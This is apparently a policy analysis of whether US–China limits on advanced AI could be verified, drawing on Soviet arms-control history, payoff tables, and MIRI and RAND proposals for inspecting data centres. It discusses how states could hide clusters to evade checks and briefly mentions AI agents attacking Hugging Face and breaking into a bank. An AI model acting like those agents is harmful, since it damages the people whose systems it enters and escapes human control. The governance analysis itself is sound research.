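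This episode is the best evidence for advocates of cooperation, because a secretive government let foreign officers live beside one of its missile plants. But once Moscow accepted intrusive inspection, American negotiators dropped their demand to inspect almost anywhere at short notice, partly because they did not want Soviet inspectors in American defence plants.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and both countries abandoned the treaty in 2019. Krepon guesses that Russian generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had conceded over their predecessors' objections. The timing suggests that the inspections had helped keep Russia in compliance, though Russia's government and its neighbours' missile forces had also changed a great deal by then.

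### Velikhov opens the doors

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and asked the United States to join him. Reagan refused, citing doubts about verification. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, then arranged for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up seismic monitors near the closed test site at Semipalatinsk. The group's team, led by Thomas Cochran, began work on the first station on 9 July 1986, over strong objections from the Soviet military.

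Documents that Hoffman published show that Soviet motives were mixed. The Central Committee told its propaganda department to exploit the monitoring project, and the military obtained a promise that the monitors would be switched off if Soviet testing resumed, as it did in February 1987. But the project also helped show that outsiders could monitor a test ban from inside the Soviet Union. The moratorium itself was a signal that required sacrifice, because the Soviet Union went without tests for about 18 months while the United States continued testing.

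Velikhov also brought American congressmen to the Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1987, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. Earlier that year he had proposed opening the Sary Shagan test range, where the Pentagon claimed the Soviet Union had lasers able to attack satellites. The Central Committee refused after its staff pointed out that visitors would see how old the equipment was. When Americans finally visited in 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers he called "sort of a relic". A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore ambiguous evidence of cheating, and a Chinese laboratory might likewise turn visitors away because it is further behind than it claims.

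Advocates of cooperation hope that scientists such as Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng could do what Velikhov did. But Velikhov could get orders from the Soviet leadership that opened military sites to foreigners, and no Chinese AI scientist is known to have done anything similar at a frontier laboratory. Scientists can also use their access to leaders to work against arms control. Leitenberg names a small group of senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences among those who kept the germ weapons programme going.

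### Did fear predict compliance?

Stalin showed little fear of the atomic bomb or of an arms race, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, seems to have been truly frightened. General Andrian Danilevich later told American interviewers about a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked several times whether the launch would have real consequences. Gorbachev's fear is better documented, and he acted on it by halting nuclear tests and giving up missiles.

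| Episode | Leader's apparent fear of nuclear war | How outsiders could check | Soviet conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Low (Stalin) | No agreement to check | Built the bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention | High (Brezhnev, Gorbachev) | Defectors and spies | Cheated throughout |
| ABM Treaty radar | High (Brezhnev, Gorbachev) | Satellites | Cheated, then admitted it |
| INF Treaty | High (Gorbachev) | Satellites and inspectors | Destroyed the missiles |

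Brezhnev's government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972 and later broke both. His fear of nuclear war did not extend to biological weapons, which Soviet planners could have used against Europe or China. Fear may even have encouraged the breach of the ABM Treaty, since the Krasnoyarsk radar that violated it was meant to warn of an American attack. Similarly, a Chinese leader who feared American superintelligence might have more reason to pursue his own in secret.

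Gorbachev is the most useful comparison because he dealt with germ weapons and missiles in the same years. He complied with the missile treaty, which had inspectors, but lied about the germ weapons programme, which had none. His sincerity about nuclear war is hard to doubt, yet he deceived George H. W. Bush about Soviet work on anthrax and plague weapons. He also did not fully control his own state. Leitenberg says military officials habitually lied to him and to the Politburo, so even a leader who wanted to comply fully might have failed.

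It seems that fear helped persuade Soviet leaders to negotiate, but that their compliance depended more on whether others could detect and punish a breach. Detection alone was not enough, since the programme continued after a defector exposed it. This conclusion rests on only four episodes, which are famous partly because they were dramatic. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the 1946 negotiations are in effect a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how officials formed beliefs and made decisions, and giving less weight to outcomes.

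### How far the analogy reaches China

Writers on AI use this history to argue both for and against the prospect of rival powers agreeing to limits. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on existential dangers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a full draft treaty and links its provisions to existing agreements. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, however, finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

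The INF Treaty fits the sceptics' rule fairly well, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept long-range missiles that could hit many of the same targets. Similarly, when the United States gave up germ weapons, it still had nuclear ones. It is hard to say what would replace superintelligence. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons gain a country little once it can retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

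AI has also caused no disaster comparable to the atomic bombings of Japan. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents alarmed people, but negotiators in 1946 had photographs of two destroyed cities. Advocates of cooperation sometimes suggest that a comparable AI disaster would make agreement possible. Stalin's response to Hiroshima is a reason to doubt this, because he sped up his own nuclear programme.

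Governments built the first atomic bombs, whereas companies build most advanced AI. China's Communist Party can give orders to Z.AI more easily than the American government can to Anthropic, but officials in either country may know less about what happens inside an AI laboratory than Soviet generals knew about their missiles. American firms would probably dislike Chinese inspectors at least as much as defence contractors disliked Soviet ones.

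A missile has few civilian uses, but a data centre can train a dangerous model one month and a translation service the next. AI is closer to biology in this respect, where Biopreparat's civilian status helped to hide weapons work. The comparison is less discouraging for hardware because, according to CyberScoop, only a handful of companies make the processors that leading models need. Governments could track these processors much as they track uranium.

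The United States trades far more with China than it did with the Soviet Union, so both countries have more ways to punish a breach of an agreement without going to war, though they also have more to quarrel about.

Defining a violation may be the greatest difficulty. The ABM Treaty's rule concerned where an enormous building stood and which way it faced, yet the two governments argued about it for years, and Soviet officials made a counter-accusation about an American radar in Greenland. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to decide whether a system that rewrites part of its own training code is improving itself, and whether a laboratory that only studies this has broken the rules. The Biological Weapons Convention avoided a similar problem by leaving research out, but AI research may itself produce the dangerous system.

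Trust affects which safety technologies the two sides can share, as well as which agreements they can sign. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work by Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing methods for controlling advanced AI is likely to require the same.

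China's own arms control record is more relevant than Brezhnev's. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since hosted hundreds of international inspections, so the party does not reject foreign inspectors on principle. But it has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, and its leaders may see advanced AI as more like nuclear weapons than like a chemical plant.

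## Whether verification makes Chinese sincerity irrelevant

If the risk of being caught would restrain China as it did the Soviet Union, what Xi believes would matter less to Americans than whether inspectors could detect violations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that an AI agreement's political feasibility can also depend on whether states can tell if the others are complying.

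### Two games

Suppose the United States and China promise not to build AI beyond some limit, and neither can check whether the other is keeping the promise. The table gives illustrative scores for the four possible outcomes from one government's point of view, with 4 as the best.

| Outcome | A government that mainly wants the lead | A government that mainly fears the technology |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival complies | 4 | 3 |
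| Both comply | 3 | 4 |
| Both cheat | 2 | 2 |
| It complies and its rival cheats | 1 | 1 |

A government that mainly wants the lead does better by cheating, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival complies, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival cheats. Two such governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both will cheat and score 2, although each would score 3 if both complied.

A government that mainly fears the technology is in what game theorists call an assurance game. It most wants nobody to build the system, but it will still build if it expects its rival to, because the worst outcome is to be the only one without it. If q is the probability that the rival complies, the frightened government should comply when

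4q + 1(1 − q) > 3q + 2(1 − q)

which simplifies to q > ½. So even a sincere government needs to think its rival is more likely than not to keep its word.

Without inspection, an agreement works only if both governments are sincere and each believes the other is. Chinese leaders who feared catastrophic AI risk but distrusted Washington would still race to develop AI, and to outsiders they would look much like leaders motivated by ambition. Trump's talk of winning at AI gives Beijing its own reason to distrust Washington.

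### When cheating stops paying

Inspection makes cheating risky. Let G be what a government gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if the other side catches it, and p the probability that this happens, with compliance counted as zero. Cheating fails to pay when the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

pL > (1 − p)G

Adding pG to both sides gives p(G + L) > G, and so

p > G / (G + L)

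| Case | G | L | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain | 10 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Very large gain | 100 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Very large gain, heavier penalty | 100 | 200 | 0.33 |
| Very large gain, reduced by fear | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |

The last row shows how concern about AI helps. Suppose a government would gain 100 from a secret project but sees a 10% chance that the system will escape its control, causing a loss of 800. The expected loss is 80, which leaves a net gain of 20, and the chance of detection needed to deter the project falls from 83% to 50%. Inspectors would find 50% much easier to achieve, but inspection would still be necessary. The government would comply without it only if it put the chance of disaster above 12.5%, because the expected loss would then exceed the gain.

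A leader's fear of AI makes G smaller if he thinks his own engineers might lose control of a system, but larger if he mainly fears American superintelligence, because a secret project would also be his insurance against it.

Inspectors must also detect a secret project before it succeeds. If they have a 30% chance of finding it in any one year, a project that takes three years has a 66% chance of being caught, but one that takes a few weeks has very little. L may shrink to almost nothing if the project succeeds, since a government that already had superintelligence might be impossible to punish.

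### What inspectors could find

The value of p depends on technology that is mostly unfinished. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, studied how one state could check another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They divide the job into four checks:

1. The data centres a state has declared did the work it says they did.
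2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no large amount of other work in secret.
4. The state has no large hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to get caught, so p for the whole system is roughly the detection rate of its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports from known data centres but only 40% of hidden data centres, p is about 40%. In the examples above, a 40% chance of getting caught would deter a government with a modest gain from cheating but not one with a very large gain.

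Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, a full version of any one layer could be sufficient by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they computed | Lone researchers have broken similar features, and each side may distrust the other's suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
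| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare a data centre's activity with its declared work and rerun samples of it | Imprecise, and some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations to the other side in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
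| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Hard for third parties to confirm |

The last three layers need little new technology, so governments could start using them soon. They work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper credits 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper credits 1,254, without counting most of the people who built the data centres. But a state could limit a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and AI that does more of the engineering would make such a team more practical. Potential whistleblowers in China would also have to worry about the Ministry of State Security. The working paper suggests regular in-person meetings between staff and foreign inspectors, which would need Beijing's consent.

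The technical layers could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until much more research is done. Existing chips may have flaws that nobody can repair, and replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. There has been some practical progress, including a British pilot that used chip security features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to collect raw evidence of what a known cluster is computing without a processor that both sides trust. It does not address undeclared clusters, which would remain the obvious place to cheat.

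### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* turns many of these methods into treaty text. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it began. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility.

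MIRI gives governments 120 days to register all such clusters, though its timetable allows two years for finding the smallest. The next table combines its estimates of how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the banned level and how easily others could find it.

| Cluster size, in H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Hard to hide |
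| 10,000 | About 1 day | Probably good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Starting to become difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

Large data centres are easy to find because they need as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect their power lines and waste heat. A thousand H100 chips draw only about 700 kilowatts, as much as many ordinary factories. A cluster of that size could exceed MIRI's limit in under two weeks, and satellites would probably not detect it.

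A higher limit would be easier to verify because only large clusters could reach it quickly. At 10²⁶ operations, one of the thresholds in China's proposed export controls, the same thousand chips would need more than three years. But a higher limit would let both countries legally train much more powerful models. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody can say in advance how much training produces a dangerous system.

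Negotiators would also have to account for chips that are already missing from official records. MIRI's draft estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Hawks often stress how few advanced chips China makes itself. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips that year, 1 or 2% of American production. That is a severe handicap in an open race, but even 62,000 B300s could perform more than 10²⁴ operations within five hours. China's weakness in chipmaking would therefore limit the size of a secret project but not rule one out.

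Better training methods would gradually undermine any such limit. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years, a cluster of 16 chips could do what initially required more than 400. MIRI would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It counts roughly 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, few enough to interview and track, but concedes that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach unnoticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check compliance with research bans and warns that such work could also guide evaders.

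MIRI also thought it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. In August 2025 it did not think existing models were obviously good enough at AI research for this gap in verification to matter much. If Amodei is right about how much AI now helps build its successors, the gap matters more now.

Dependable monitoring built into chips may also arrive too late. MIRI expects that chips with this feature would take another two to five years to develop, and that fitting it to existing chips could take one or two more. Until then, inspectors would have to be present in person. Amodei fears that a dangerous swarm of agents could be less than a year away.

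### Where sincerity still matters

Verification can check compliance only after a government has signed an agreement. Leaders will sign only if they think mutual restraint is worth letting foreigners into their data centres, and a government that sees little danger will rarely think so. MIRI acknowledged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

Sincere leaders would also need institutions able to negotiate. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies have a stake in the subject, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI. The American government has a similar problem. No single institution is in charge of testing models or deciding on their release, and the evaluation process that Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary.

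Sincerity matters again when inspectors ask to visit a suspicious site. Under the draft agreement, a country would have to open the site within 24 hours of an order, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But both the United States and China must consent to the order, so each could block any inspection of its own sites. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. These rules may be necessary to get either country to join, but they make the most important inspections depend on the goodwill of the country under suspicion.

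A government that keeps the agreement must also make its companies comply. Because China's binding AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public, regulators might not know what a laboratory was training for its own use. If inspectors found a violation, they would have to decide whether the state was behind it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory and treating a failure to report as a sign of complicity. That seems reasonable for a large data centre, but it could punish an honest government that had missed a small one.

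Much of the evidence would be ambiguous, so prior trust would still matter. If a test raised an alarm at 80% of cheating sites and 5% of innocent ones, an alarm would multiply the odds that a site was cheating by 16. An observer who had put the chance of cheating at 10% should then raise it to 64%, and might demand that the data centre shut down. One who had put it at 2% should raise it to about 25%, and would probably ask for an explanation. The working paper recommends gradual responses, starting with questions and moving to closer inspection, temporary pauses and partial penalties.

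Inspectors can establish what a country is doing now, but not whether it will leave the agreement next year. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its AI chips. A country that has decided to race would have little reason to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips for permitted uses, a country with 100,000 of them could reach the banned level of training within hours of expelling the inspectors, though it would need longer to build anything like superintelligence. MIRI mentions stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but doesn't include them in the draft.

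### How hawks and advocates reply

Hawks can accept the compliance condition and still reject the agreement. Superintelligence could be worth more to a government than any previous weapon, so G may be enormous, and the tools for raising p don't yet work reliably. Hawks can also doubt that L is large enough. MIRI would allow sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a country that tried to build superintelligence, but an American president might not dare to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. If Beijing expected only sanctions, L might be far too small. MIRI itself says its plan would give up the American lead in AI, which hawks regard as their protection against a Chinese violation.

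Advocates of cooperation answer that hawks compare an imperfect agreement with perfect safety, when the likely alternative is an open race. A secret project would have to be small, avoid known suppliers and trust everyone involved, so it would probably progress more slowly than one run openly. Chinese leaders also wouldn't know their chance of being caught, because they could never be sure that American intelligence had missed a hidden data centre. Six weak layers of verification that fail for different reasons could be much harder to evade than any one of them. Advocates add that the United States would have to submit to the same checks, because Chinese leaders have no more reason to rely on American promises than American leaders have to rely on Chinese ones.

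The hawks are right that, for now, an agreement that depended on finding every cluster of a thousand chips, or on policing research, would require a good deal of trust in Beijing. The advocates' case is stronger for rules about very large training runs, which need facilities that are hard to hide, and for modest rules that neither country would gain much by breaking. Their case also gives both countries a reason to test monitoring equipment now, before they agree on what to limit.

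Verification could also help governments that care little about catastrophe. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could check how buyers use its exported chips, it could replace some of its bans on whole countries with narrower limits on dangerous uses. American companies could then sell more chips. Beijing would have a commercial reason to admit inspectors even if Xi thought the risk of losing control of AI was small.

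## Observations that would change each side's mind

Inspectors cannot yet find every hidden computing cluster, so an AI agreement would still require some trust in Beijing. How much trust is reasonable depends partly on what China does next. The next table uses likelihood ratios to update the belief of an observer who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that China's leaders would accept binding limits on AI. The numbers are invented for illustration.

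| Observation | Probability if leaders would accept limits | Probability if they would not | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi warns about loss of control | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Xi never mentions it | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 10% |
| China makes a costly sacrifice this year | 20% | 2% | 10 | 81% |
| China makes no such sacrifice this year | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | 26% |

The calculation for the speech starts from odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.64, a probability of 39%. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 4.3, a probability of 81%.

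On these numbers, Xi's silence would have lowered the observer's belief more than his speech raised it, because even unwilling leaders often talk about safety. A year without a sacrifice is weak evidence, since willing leaders would seldom make one in any given year. Three such years would lower the observer's belief to about 19% if each were independent evidence.

The ratio of 10 also assumes that the observer knows why China made the sacrifice. A halted training run, for example, could result from a shortage of computing power. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, has told analysts that such a shortage will slow the training of his company's models. If a shortage had a 20% chance of halting a run whatever the leaders wanted, an unexplained halt would have a ratio of only about 1.7, and the observer's belief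 would rise to 42% instead of 81%.

### What people have said would persuade them

Eli Lifland comes closest to saying in advance what would change his mind. He would end his proposed American pause only if Beijing seemed determined to race. For this to work as a test, he and his critics would have to agree on what counts as evidence of that determination.

Dario Amodei's main condition concerns the American lead, so a speech by Xi could not meet it. Better verification might change his mind, because he cites the difficulty of checking compliance as an obstacle to a deal. Extending the lead might not be enough to persuade him, since "as large as possible" doesn't specify how large is enough.

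Events could soon test the disagreement between Anthropic and Peter Salib over whether a large American lead makes China more willing to deal. The newest American chip rules make it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries. Mint cites an estimate that such remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, with smuggled chips supplying another fifth. If the American lead widens in 2027, it would favour Anthropic's view if Beijing then offered more in the official dialogue, and Salib's if it offered less or walked out.

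In the next table, only the entries with a name attached report what someone has said. The others are inferred from each camp's arguments. "Not established" is weaker than "no", because a laboratory could halt a training run without telling anyone.

| Observation | Hawks' likely reading | Advocates' likely reading | Bears mainly on | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing halts a domestic training run | A technical fault or too few chips | Safety can outrank growth | Priority | Not established |
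| Beijing restricts open weights | Protection of trade secrets | Officials fear misuse | Belief and priority | Partly, in draft export controls that largely exempt open models |
| China admits foreign inspectors to AI sites | They see what Beijing wants them to see | China will accept being bound | Commitment | Not established, and no US–China AI agreement provides for it |
| China reports a dangerous incident at home | Useful only if others can check the details | Leaders fear an accident more than embarrassment | Priority | Not established for the government, though outsiders reported on Kimi K3 |
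| An outside evaluator works inside a Chinese laboratory | The party controls the evaluator | Developers accept scrutiny before release | Priority, or commitment if the evaluator is foreign | Not established, though foreigners have tested released models |
| The state starts a crash programme | Beijing is determined to race (Lifland's condition for resuming) | Washington provoked it (Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear) | Priority | Transformer found no move to centralise computing power |
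| Inspectors find a concealed cluster | China's promises are worthless | Inspection works, and a company may be to blame | Commitment | No agreement yet exists for China to breach |

The admission of foreign inspectors would probably be the most persuasive of these observations, because China would have little reason to let them in if the hawks were right. A right to visit sites that Beijing had not chosen would be much stronger evidence than a visit to one showpiece data centre.

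Chinese companies have begun to admit that AI agents can go wrong. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke mentions a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". DeepSeek risks little by warning about agents in general, far less than it would by reporting that its own agent had broken into a Chinese bank.

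A crash programme to build advanced AI would be the clearest evidence against the view that China's leaders fear catastrophic risk, though leaders who feared it but distrusted Washington could start one too. The evidence would be stronger if China's leaders had just rejected a limit that inspectors could check on both sides.

Restrictions on open models would still be hard to interpret. Officials also discussed tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology in last July's talks on foreign access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Xi's words don't help much in predicting restrictions either. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that some readers thought Xi had settled the matter when he encouraged open source in his July speech, although his next point was about risk and control.

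### The predicted clampdown

On 23 November 2026 *The New York Times* published an opinion article headlined "China's A.I. Freak out Is Coming. Just Wait." According to the hostile summary in a Global Times reply, the article predicted that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, and argued that American researchers who fear a slowdown would hand China the lead should therefore be patient.

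Thompson (2026) says in *How China Thinks About AI* that he often hears this argument: America must slow down, it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. If China is about to restrain its own companies, the claim that China won't slow down is wrong and the argument fails.

"Freak-out" is too vague to check, and the *Global Times* mentions no date. A version that people could bet on might read as follows.

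By 30 September 2027, China's central government will publicly order at least one leading Chinese developer to stop, delay or seek permission for the training or release of a model. The government will cite the model's dangerous abilities or the risk of losing control of it, and the order will apply inside China as well as to exports.

This wording excludes crackdowns over political content, jobs or trade secrets, as well as companies that run short of chips. A mandatory standard for agents would count only if failing it could stop a launch. The deadline matches the outer limit of Amodei's warning about a dangerous swarm of agents. A clampdown in 2029 might prove the article right, but it would be of little use to a hawk who has to decide what to do in 2027.

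The prediction has some logic. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk Americans were debating, and said that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". On that view, Beijing should begin to fear AI once Chinese models are capable enough. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Xi will "license, lock down, or let it rip" once a Chinese model equals Anthropic's Mythos. Licensing or a lockdown would fulfil the prediction if it covered domestic use. If Z.AI did match Mythos in August, Beijing's first response looks closer to letting it rip.

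A clampdown could also have causes other than fear of runaway AI. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, argues that pushing AI into every part of Chinese life could speed up social unrest, and the party would have familiar reasons to respond to that. A clampdown could also be part of the cycle of loosening and tightening that Singer and Sheehan describe. But if American chip controls set Chinese AI back in 2027, that cycle would lead to looser rules, so a clampdown that year would be better evidence of fear.

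Even then, a hawk would want to know where the researchers went. An order that closed a project at Z.AI and moved its staff to a secret state laboratory would satisfy the wording above but would hardly slow China down.

The *Global Times* replied that there is no freak-out "now or on the horizon" and that "that is simply not how China's governance works." The sudden crackdown on Ant Group in 2020 is hard to reconcile with that claim. The newspaper also credits China with "robust measures to ensure AI safety", so it could describe almost any clampdown as orderly policy. Its denial is therefore better evidence of how Chinese media would present a clampdown than of whether one is coming.

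Global Times' *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?* reports that Thomas Friedman, a columnist at *The New York Times*, expects a "perfect AI storm" in about 2027 that may force China and the United States to discuss regulation. They already began an official AI dialogue in September 2026, so a useful version of his forecast would require more than talks, such as both governments publishing a draft rule that binds their own companies.

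### How each camp explains away evidence

A hawk who dismisses a worried speech as propaganda can't also treat the absence of such a speech as proof of indifference. If insincere leaders would give the speech as often as sincere ones, neither the speech nor silence is evidence of what they believe. The same is true of the *Qiushi* article on human survival, and a hawk who dismisses it also has to explain why an insincere party would want its own officials to read it. Propaganda is an easier explanation for texts that foreigners are likely to read, and sometimes it is correct. Thorbecke, who is not a hawk, thinks Beijing "clearly aimed" the English edition of Framework 3.0 at Western audiences.

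American worries about the race can also persist despite contrary evidence. Qian observes that when benchmarks show Chinese models behind, people ask whether China has an advantage that benchmarks miss. That could be true, but someone who says it should be able to name a result that would reassure them.

Advocates can excuse a failed prediction by saying that Washington provoked China. This is often a reasonable explanation, since American chip controls and trade blacklists are real and Chinese officials respond to them, but it can excuse almost anything. An advocate might predict that China won't start a crash programme unless Washington provokes it. Washington tightened its chip rules in the autumn of 2026 and Congress is considering more, so any programme that China started next year would count as provoked. If advocates excuse racing under provocation, they also have to give China more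 credit for restraint under provocation, and they should say beforehand how much of each they expect.

Chinese commentators do the same with American evidence. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports Chinese experts who think that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. It is hard to imagine an American position that these experts would count as sincere. Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of the *Global Times*, wrote in *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* that Amodei made his call because he had run into an AI he could not control, and certainly not because of a sudden awakening of responsibility towards humanity. Hu treats the warning as a confession of American failure, which lets him take the danger seriously without giving Amodei any credit for warning of it.

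Predictions written down in advance make this harder, because neither side can later claim to have expected the result all along. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an advocate gives the clampdown defined above a 40% chance and a hawk gives it 10%. Someone who initially trusts their views of China equally should put 80% on the advocate's view if the clampdown happens, because the advocate thought it four times as likely. If the deadline passes without one, the same person should put 60% on the hawk's view.

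The two sides could still disagree about whether an event counts as evidence. A Chinese regulator might delay a model without giving a reason, or give one reason in public and another in private. It would help if they chose a referee and wrote down their possible excuses beforehand. A hawk could list the acts he would not dismiss as propaganda, and an advocate could name the American measures that would justify China in racing to build AI. If the advocate's list includes measures already in force, readers will see that very little could prove his prediction wrong.

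### The same tests in Washington

Trump fails the tests of commitment more openly than Xi does. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that in September 2026, just after Xi's visit, Trump said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". If he dislikes cooperation because the US is leading, he seems unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. His rejection of global AI regulation in Shenzhen also suggests this.

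A Chinese official could apply the same arithmetic to American leaders. If he gave them a 30% chance of accepting binding limits, and thought such a refusal three times as likely from leaders who would not accept limits as from leaders who would, he should lower his estimate to about 13%. Trump may have been bargaining, though Americans seldom make that allowance for Chinese officials.

The American record on priority is more mixed. ChinaTalk says the White House created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models" because of Mythos's potential for cyberattacks. If Xi did this, many advocates would say the clampdown had arrived. Yet Trump has likened fears that AI will kill everyone to "hoaxes". A government can therefore restrain its companies over hacking while its leader dismisses the risk of extinction, so a Chinese clampdown over hacking wouldn't show that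 Xi fears extinction.

A government may also tighten control of AI companies because it wants power over them. Interconnected's *The Great American Tech Crackdown Is Looking Like China’s* describes American interest in "golden shares", which give a state special rights in a company, and compares Amodei with Jack Ma, who lectured regulators and then faced more regulation than he wanted. Observers in Beijing would find this familiar, and could easily read American safety rules as part of the same effort to control companies.

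American companies are better than their government at reporting accidents. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) notes that other laboratories followed with reports about their own agents. These disclosures are evidence about the companies, and perhaps about the press and courts they face, but they show little about what Trump would report to Xi.

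An observer in Beijing could easily compile a list of promising signals from America. VOA quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Both statements are genuine, but they would be a badly misleading guide to Trump's policy, and a list of Chinese scientists' warnings has the same weakness as a guide to Xi's.

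American evidence also goes out of date faster. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that Chinese scholars see Trump's permissive approach to AI becoming a minority position in Washington. They expect politicians who slow American laboratories to impose a matching slowdown on Chinese ones, so they might well see an American pause as containment even if Americans sincerely feared AI.
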